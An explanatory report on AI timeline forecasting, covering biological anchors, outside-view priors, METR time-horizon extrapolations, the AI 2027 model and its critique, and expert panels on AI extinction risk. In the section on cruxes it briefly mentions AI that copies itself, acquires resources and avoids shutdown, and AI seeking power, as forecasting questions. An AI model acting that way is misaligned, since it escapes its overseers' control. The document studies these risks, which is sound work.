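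The date was wrong mainly because of weak evidence about one number in the model, but most of the public argument had been about the anchors. Alexander found that keeping only the human brain, with lessons of hours to days, barely changes the result. Faster growth also makes the anchors matter less. At the observed rate, the gap between the lifetime and evolution anchors corresponds to about 13 years of growth instead of more than 30. The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses, and had mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside.

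Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but not for the reason he emphasised. Developers have gone far beyond GPT-4 while still training neural networks by gradient descent, the method Cotra had in mind. Since 2024 they have also let models compute for longer before answering, but Alexander doesn't think this change is big enough to be the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected.

With Epoch's figures, a successor to Cotra's model gives an arrival date of 2030. Alexander counts this as a success for the approach because it matches what informed people now expect. But matching current opinion is a weaker test than matching the actual arrival date, and Crox had five years of data that Cotra lacked. The correction shows that her framework could be updated sensibly with new evidence, but not that anyone in 2020 could have relied on it for a date.

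### Kokotajlo's settings and Cotra's revisions

Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet in 2020, changing each input to a value he thought more accurate, and getting an early median date of around 2030. He considered the framework the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. He thought forecasters should adjust its inputs until they believed them, rather than simply average its result with those of cruder methods.

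He disagreed with Cotra about the table of anchors. In *AI Timelines*, he explained that he had become less enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain, and that he thought a great deal of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones would be enough. He therefore put much more weight on the anchors that needed the least computing power. He accepted Cotra's structure, so the two could trace their disagreement to particular cells of a spreadsheet, which Cotra and Yudkowsky could not do.

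Yudkowsky regards the model's flexibility as a defect. In December 2025 he returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, arguing that bad timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding. In the discussion afterward, he asked Kokotajlo why anyone should trust a model that yields 2030 or 2050 equally easily, since people could start with a date and look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions and that his own still played a central part. A written model lets others see which inputs someone chose, but not whether that person chose them before or after seeing the date.

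Cotra's forecasts moved towards Kokotajlo's. In 2022 she brought her median for transformative AI forward to 2040. She had decided that AI could be transformative without automating all of science, because automating AI research would soon lead to the rest. This lower bar also made training on long tasks seem less necessary. The revision therefore changed her target, her model and the weights she gave its hypotheses. In March 2026, while working at METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

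### Forecasting without looking inside

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, asked what someone who knew almost nothing about how AI works should believe. His "semi-informative priors" use only when research began, how much effort has gone into it since, and the fact that nobody has succeeded yet. The model treats research as a series of trials, all of which have failed so far.

The classic formula for this is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a first trial an even chance and lowers the estimate with each failure. An even chance of building human-level AI in the first year is absurd, so Davidson replaced it with lower values. In a simple version of the model, if the first trial had a chance *p* and *n* trials have failed, then:

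*chance of success in the next m trials = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)*

Suppose that research began in 1956 and that AI had not arrived by 2020. The chance of success by 2036 then depends on assumptions that the history of AI cannot supply:

| Assumptions | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|
| One trial a year, first-trial chance 1 in 300 | 4% |
| One trial a year, first-trial chance 1 in 100 | 9% |
| One trial a year, first-trial chance 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 20% |
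| First-trial chance 1 in 300, but as much effort in the next 16 years as in the previous 64 | 15% |

This is an outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. Cotra's model takes an inside view, which starts from the mechanism of the case at hand. In 2023 Epoch AI compared the two approaches:

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
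| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |

The models give similar forecasts for 2030 but diverge after that. According to Epoch, this is because outside-view models allow for several breakthroughs that nobody can foresee, while inside-view models extrapolate the inputs that researchers already understand.

Epoch asked its staff how much they trusted each of five models. On average, they gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.50 and Davidson's 0.28. One staff member gave them 0.83 and 0.08, and another gave them 0.42 and 0.50. If we apply each person's weights to the models' published probabilities, the first gets about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and the second about 26%. Both were weighing the same five models, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from their method of weighting them.

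An outside view needs a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to learn from, and the choice is rarely obvious. Davidson treats AI roughly as an ambitious research project. Another model in Epoch's comparison compares it to the rare occasions when the world economy moved to a faster mode of growth, and gives a probability of 8% by 2050. Yudkowsky put Cotra's report in the class of failed forecasts based on biology, but he refused to treat Moravec's figure as a base rate for AI because he thought evolution building a brain was too unlike engineers building a machine. A forecaster needs some idea of how two cases work to judge whether they are alike, so the outside view depends on an inside view.

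Events through 2026 hardly change the estimate from the simplest form of Davidson's model. With one trial a year and a first-trial chance of 1 in 300, the yearly chance falls from 0.275% in 2020 to 0.270% in 2026, because six more years count as six more failures. The arrival of systems that can write software does not affect this figure. Counting computing power or researchers as trials would raise the chance, but the estimate would still not reflect what the systems can do. That is acceptable in a prior, which is what Davidson aimed to produce, but a forecaster who relied on the prior alone would be discarding most of the evidence.

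### When forecasters supply the inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk, with 80 superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts. Some of the tournament's questions matched inputs to models like Cotra's. Rose Hadshar and the institute later put the answers into Epoch's Direct Approach model. That model resembles Cotra's, but it bases its estimate of the computation needed on scaling laws (the regular relationships between a network's training and its performance) instead of on brains.

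| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Participants' direct answer for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Changing the inputs alone moved the forecast date by decades. Growth in spending mattered most. Epoch's range was 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' answers implied 6% to 11%. Some superforecasters thought that money was no longer easy to raise, or that firms would run out of text to train on.

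But the participants' direct answers were far lower than the model's results with their own inputs. In a swap test that starts from Epoch's 76%, using the superforecasters' inputs lowers the result by 23 points, to 53%. Their direct answer was another 49 points lower, which the inputs don't explain. If a superforecaster gave the model a weight of *w* and thought transformative AI impossible otherwise, the direct answer would be 53% × *w*, so *w* would be about 7%. The same calculation gives about 25% for the experts. These weights are upper limits, since any chance of transformative AI arriving in a way the model doesn't cover would lower them.

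The low weights may overstate participants' distrust of the model. Hadshar and the institute replaced only the inputs for spending and algorithms, so participants may have thought that AI needs far more computation than Epoch thought, which would be a disagreement about another input rather than distrust of the model. The direct question was also about a year in which world GDP rises at least 15% above its previous peak. Someone could expect extremely capable AI and still doubt that it would make the economy grow that fast.

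Noise may also explain some of the gap. During the tournament, the same superforecasters had given a median of 2.75% for such growth by 2100, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for 2070. Either they changed their minds or they couldn't reliably distinguish between such small probabilities. But an error of one or two percentage points cannot explain a gap of 49 percentage points.

Some of their inputs now look wrong. The superforecasters' answers implied that algorithms would become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year until 2030, while Alexander uses an estimate of three times. Better inputs would have made the model's date earlier, but if the participants gave the model so little weight, their direct answers would have changed little.

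### Erdil and the other half of the forecast

The 2023 exchange between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil shows the same problem, because Erdil said how much he trusted models like Cotra's. Davidson's later model extends Cotra's to let AI speed up its own development. Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of such models, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra's median of 13 years. His own median was 40 years because he saw no other clear path to AI if they were wrong.

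Suppose, for example, that the compute models give an 80% chance within 40 years and everything else gives 20%. Weighting the two equally gives a 50% chance, so the median is 40 years. Giving Erdil better estimates of chip prices would change only the compute models' 80%.

Cotra thought that 50% was too low for such a broad class of models, and noted that Moravec had used one and that his forecast now looked very good. Erdil replied that if AI arrived around 2037, Moravec would have been wrong by a factor of two, because he had predicted a wait of 22 years and the actual wait would be 49. Neither disputed the dates. Erdil also trusted his own reasoning less than the others trusted theirs. He had once accepted the evolution anchor as a solid upper limit, then realised that it ignored a selection effect, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, however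 unlikely that was. Correcting for this turned out not to matter, but he hadn't anticipated the problem and expected that he had missed other things.

Cotra and Kokotajlo used more similar methods, but their forecasts still differed by nine years. They agreed that language models were worse than people at learning new skills from a few examples, and that unusual inputs could cause the models to make mistakes. Kokotajlo expected engineers to work around these weaknesses quickly. Cotra thought that each would probably take more scale or more work to overcome, and that when the choice is between four years and longer, nearly every doubt is a reason to expect longer. She had also seen useful products arrive about two years later than she had expected, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had underestimated such delays. The moderator concluded that the specific points discussed explained some of the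 gap, but probably not most of it.

Kokotajlo's four years would end in 2027. By the start of 2026 he was forecasting late 2029 for a different milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved that forecast to mid-2028, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his group's forecasts slightly earlier again. Both he and Cotra have repeatedly found recent progress faster than they had last predicted.

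In 2025, Erdil still argued for timelines of several decades because he thought AI lacked many of the abilities needed to replace remote workers. Revenue has been the hardest evidence to reconcile with his view. In the 2023 exchange, he had pictured individual AI labs earning perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years. OpenAI earned about $4 billion in 2024, and if its revenue kept tripling each year, it would pass $30 billion in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists rapid revenue growth first among the year's developments, but it also lists AI's continuing trouble with running a business and gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

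If revenue growth this fast was twice as likely under the compute models as under Erdil's alternative, his 50% weight on the compute models should rise to 67%. But he had always expected AI to have a large effect on the economy, even if it failed to automate its own research. He could therefore accept the revenue figures and still think such growth was about equally likely under both.

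## Different curves through the same AI measurements

In March 2025, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a chart of how long a task each leading AI system could complete, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. The chart gave forecasters who distrusted comparisons with the brain more direct evidence. The points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters all had access to the data, but those who extrapolated the trend reached dates years apart because they fitted different curves to the same points.

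### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

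If every doubling of task length halves a system's odds of success, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour has odds of 1 to 2 on two-hour tasks (a 33% chance) and 4 to 1 on 15-minute tasks (an 80% chance). Its 80% horizon is therefore 15 minutes. Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

METR first estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 it expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 systems again. METR (2026) reports these doubling times:

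| Systems included | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row stayed the same partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest systems. The recent trend became steeper because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

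How far back a forecaster looks affects the forecast even more than the choice of tasks does. An AI system's time horizon would take about four years to grow from one hour to a working month (167 hours) if it doubled every 196 days, but less than two years if it doubled every 89 days.

A forecaster can also accept that the fast trend is real without expecting it to continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 blog post, attributes the speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for successful attempts. AI companies had been expanding this training very quickly, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their computing power. The post therefore predicts a return to seven-month doublings by 2027. Even so, two years of fast growth would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

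### What the measurements leave uncertain

By early 2026 the newest systems could complete most of METR's tasks, which made their horizons hard to estimate. METR estimated a horizon of 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February, 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. In January, Cotra had calculated that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody could tell whether progress had accelerated.

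METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The expanded set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths were estimates.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) warns that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software tasks. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* mentions that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

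Even within software, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Much of the growth between them was within this easier range, but the growth since then has been above it.

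METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can score them. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept growing exponentially, but systems were weaker where they had to use judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

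### How the choice of curve drives the date

Take a system with a one-hour horizon that will double in seven months. If every later doubling also takes seven months, the time to reach a horizon of *H* hours is:

*months = 7 × log₂(H)*

A working month is 7.4 doublings away, so it takes 52 months. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last: 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67. The first *n* doublings take 7 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) months, which is a geometric series with the sum:

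*months = 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)*

| Horizon to reach | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 21 months | 19 months |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 52 months | 38 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 77 months | 48 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 100 months | 54 months |
| Infinite | never | 70 months |

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months. That limit is the first doubling time divided by 10%. It doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the target, so even a system that started with a horizon of one second would reach every target within 70 months.

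This is a property of the formula, not evidence that AI will be able to do unlimited work on a particular day. An infinite horizon would mean that the chance of success never falls to 50%, however long the task. An AI that outperforms humans at everything need not have an infinite horizon, though some people expect it to. METR scores whether a system completes a task, not whether it does better than a person, and people also fail more often at long tasks. A forecaster can still use the accelerating curve as an approximation up to a finite target, but needs a reason to believe that doubling times will keep shrinking until that target is reached.

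Early measurements can hardly provide that reason. After one year, the constant curve gives a horizon of 3.3 hours and the accelerating curve gives 3.4. After two years, they give 11 and 16 hours. METR's margin of error for a single system has historically been about a factor of two in each direction, so the gap between the curves is still smaller than the error in one measurement. After three years, they give 35 and 116 hours, but both are beyond the range that METR's tasks could measure reliably in early 2026.

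*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four shapes to the data from the expanded tasks. They described the existing points about equally well, but gave different dates for a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years:

| Growth in the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
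| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The quadratic and power-law curves both accelerate relative to the exponential (the labels describe growth in the logarithm of the horizon). The exponential and quadratic dates are 10 months apart for the nearer target and 31 months apart for the more distant one.

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the systems from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the data would greatly alter the predicted ceiling. A METR researcher replied to the reanalysis that data from before 2023 should rule out some of its curves. When its author added those data, the curves still fitted almost equally well. AIC or BIC could select one of them, but that would not make it reliable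 years beyond the last measurement.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. It came with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding work of an AI researcher 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The model's main forecasters were Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. None of the scenario's authors had 2027 as their median date for superintelligence, but they considered it plausible.

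The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a weight of about 40% to a constant doubling time and about 40% to doublings that each took 10% less time. They also had to decide which horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years. With their central settings, the formulas above give:

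| | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months |

Using the higher threshold, which is 80 times the lower one, delays the date by 28 months on the constant curve but by only 8 on the accelerating one, where the dates for all distant targets fall close to the 45-month limit. Someone who trusts the accelerating curve therefore has little reason to argue about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

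The model then added time for the system to become cheap. It also shortened every path to allow for AI speeding up research, so even the "exponential" path bent upwards.

The forecasters preferred the other method. It began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from METR. It then extended the horizon from that point to a lower threshold and added their estimates of how long it would take to overcome several remaining obstacles, such as working with large and complex codebases.

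### The critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model and its code. The physicist objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. The model fixed that curve's rate at 10%, with no uncertainty, although the rate had a large effect on the result. When a reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still 2026, although its median moved to 2035.

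Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that a system able to do week-long tasks needs few extra skills for year-long ones. The physicist doubted this, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The model, when run backwards, also implied that AI had sped up research since 2022 by much more than Jurkovic's own estimate of 3–30%.

Some of the problems were errors or poor communication. The team had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had entered by hand. A widely shared graph of the project's "prediction" did not come from the model.

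To show how little the data settled, the physicist drew six curves that arguably fitted METR's points and read off when each would reach the two thresholds:

| Assumption about progress | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
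| Gradual acceleration with no infinite point | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

The physicist did not endorse any of the six or consider them equally likely. The two fastest have since failed as forecasts of a superhuman coder, because in the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project still placed a slightly easier milestone in the future. The other four remain possible. They rest on different assumptions about which past measurements are typical and what causes progress.

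Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several corrections and paid the physicist a $500 bounty. They denied that the critique refuted their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. At first they said the critique would not change their median much, but they later edited their reply to say it might.

Lifland had already revised the model by then. The new version treated the 10% rate as uncertain and gave about a 90% chance that doubling times would eventually start to shrink, though often after a delay. His preferred method now gave a median of 2030, about two years later than before. Since METR had not reported a slowdown, the later date came from the revised model. The physicist thought the delayed acceleration was even harder to justify than the original curve.

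### Three revisions, from December 2025 to summer 2026

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model with one that forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point when AI would matter more to a company's coding than its human engineers. Kokotajlo put this milestone in late 2029. With Lifland's settings, the old model had given December 2028 for a somewhat harder milestone, but he had distrusted the model enough to keep his own median at 2030. His median for the automated coder was early 2032, even though it is the easier milestone.

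That delay came from a change in the team's model, not from new data. METR's horizons had continued to grow at least as fast as before, but the team now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could automate all coding.

By the spring of 2026 the forecast dates had moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project brought Lifland's median to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028. New evidence prompted the revision. METR had expanded its tasks and measured three more systems, and revenue from Anthropic's coding tool had grown quickly. The forecasters then changed two of the model's settings. Kokotajlo shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

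Changing one setting at a time shows roughly how much each mattered. Suppose that the horizon starts at one hour and the doubling time stays constant. Reaching the threshold then takes 69 months with the old settings and 44 with the new ones. The faster doubling accounts for 16 to 19 months of the difference and the lower threshold for 6 to 9, depending on which setting is changed first. The actual model also includes acceleration, so its dates are earlier, but the doubling time was probably the more important change there too.

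The new doubling time came partly from evidence and partly from a choice of model. METR's figure for the whole period since 2019 had not changed, but the project revised its estimate because it thought the faster trend since 2024 better reflected the current pace. The lower threshold was based on a judgement about how capable a system seemed, which no measurement could settle.

In the summer of 2026 the project changed the model again, and this time the dates moved only slightly earlier. It had concluded that time horizon was a weak basis for the forecast, because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. So it added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. Each forecaster weighted the three measures, and the project gave uplift the most weight.

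A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would make engineers 20 times as fast. On these estimates, uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This method's result also depends heavily on the estimate of current uplift. One METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4. The same calculation gives 33 months if the current uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4.

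Kokotajlo became more confident because all three measures gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because he chose the settings for all three and they share the rest of the model. The team acknowledged that it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. It also specified that its forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some members had already been assuming this, although the project's documents had implied the opposite, so any earlier disagreement within the team may have come partly from members answering different questions.

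### Whether to draw a curve at all

Kokotajlo and Lifland defended the 2025 model as the best available and challenged others to build a better one. A commenter on the critique asked what less shoddy model people should use for their decisions. The physicist had declined to offer one and instead advised people to make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The critique is a reason to write models down. Because the project had published its code, an outsider could discover that the starting horizon barely mattered and that one of the fitted curves had no effect. Nobody can test an expert's intuition this way. But many people saw only the graph or the scenario, so they could not have known how much depended on a 10% rate that someone had chosen by judgement.

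Other critics think METR's chart is the wrong starting point. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that the original study provided little evidence about when AI could replace most workers, except that it counted against the most aggressive forecasts. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further, arguing that the chart provides almost none, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. This dispute is about evidence, so if Witkin is right, choosing a better curve won't help.

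Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolations with data on AI's performance on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI can handle much shorter tasks there than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Four months at one company is too short to establish a new trend, but such data test the assumption behind all these curves that progress on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.

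The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that forecasting is useful but thinks people should stop choosing between short and long timelines. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that anyone who confidently names a narrow range of years must assume that equally well-informed people are almost certainly wrong. Many of those people are very uncertain. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, but his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

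Ord also thinks that part of the public disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while another stresses that it will more likely take ten or twenty. Both statements are true on his distribution. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival. He also wants people who already work on AI risk not to neglect projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field.

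The project's revisions support Ord's case for wide ranges. In about a year, Lifland's median moved from 2030 to 2032 because of a new model, then back to 2030 because of new data and settings. A range only two or three years wide would have been hard to defend at any point. But Ord still has to choose the centre and shape of a broad distribution by weighing the same models and experts as everyone else.

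Those weights still affect decisions when both distributions are wide. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so on his forecast a five-year project has about an 80% chance of finishing in time. On Kokotajlo's distribution for expert-level AI, the same project would more likely than not finish too late.

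## Expert panels on AI risk and economic growth

People who argue about AI timelines in public choose their own opponents and topics, so their debates may not show what divides experts in general. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, has recruited panels of people who disagree about AI and designed studies to find out why. The panels have considered whether AI will cause human extinction and how much it will speed up economic growth.

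### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lasted from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 superforecasters and experts had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They worked alone at first, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally revised their forecasts after reading another team's reasoning.

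The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher figures than superforecasters for other threats, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the difference was much larger for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

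Readers of the results suggested several reasons for the disagreement. Many superforecasters might never have heard the main arguments for AI risk, few of the experts seemed to know machine learning well, and discussion in some teams had dwindled. Other readers suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their views. If any of these explanations was right, the views of better-informed people who argued for longer should have moved closer together.

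### Two months of structured argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this with 22 people in April and May 2023, using an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. The 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) had all taken part in the tournament, put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, and explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community.

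The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read Karnofsky's essays on AI and questioned outside experts.

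| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians fell from about 25 points to 20, but little of this change was due to the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians had begun to talk about regulation. Only one of the six mentioned understanding a relevant fact better, which was how often other species died out after humans arose.

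Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap either. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's arguments mostly matched what the other group wrote. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed one exception. The concerned group's list began with the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics left this out of their account of that group's views. The sceptics' own leading argument was that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. The omission is only one line, but it may matter more than that suggests, because an outcome will look unlikely to anyone who thinks it requires a long chain of events.

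### The search for cruxes

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's views on the risk by 2100. They and the participants came up with about 250. Participants spent around ten minutes forecasting each of the 33 most promising, and about an hour on each of four that the organisers developed further.

For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers then inferred the risk if the answer was no, since a person's current forecast should equal the average of the risks after a yes and after a no, weighted by how likely each answer is. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25%, gives a yes a 20% chance and would lower the risk to 6.2% after a yes should raise it to 29.7% after a no.

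Rosenberg and colleagues then scored the questions in two ways. "Value of information" measures how much the answer should change one person's belief on average, and "value of discrimination" measures how much it should change the gap between two people's beliefs. An answer that would change beliefs a lot adds little to either score if it is very unlikely.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by 5.35%, from 22.7 to 21.48 points.

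That is a small reduction, but a large one is hard to achieve even in theory. Suppose both people think there is a 20% chance of such a finding. The finding would move the concerned person from 25% to 45% and the sceptic from 1% to 3%. Its absence would move them to 20% and 0.5%. The gap would be 42 points with the finding and 19.5 without it, for a weighted average of 24, the same as before. If the same person stays higher whatever the answer, a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two people disagree about how likely each answer is. A low score may therefore mean that the question is unimportant, or that both groups expect much the same thing to happen by 2030.

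Because the sceptics start with low estimates, they also cannot consistently expect to raise them much. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%.

The two groups mostly cared about different questions. The concerned group would learn most from progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from real cases of AI seeking power. Answers to commonly debated questions, such as how AI will affect the economy in the next few years, would do little to change either group's views. But both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This could be conformity, but the organisers think it more likely that people would take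 a change of mind among trusted colleagues as a sign of important news.

### What divided the two groups

By the end, the participants had seen much of the same evidence. They also agreed on an often disputed part of the model, how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

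The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about what would happen after that. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%.

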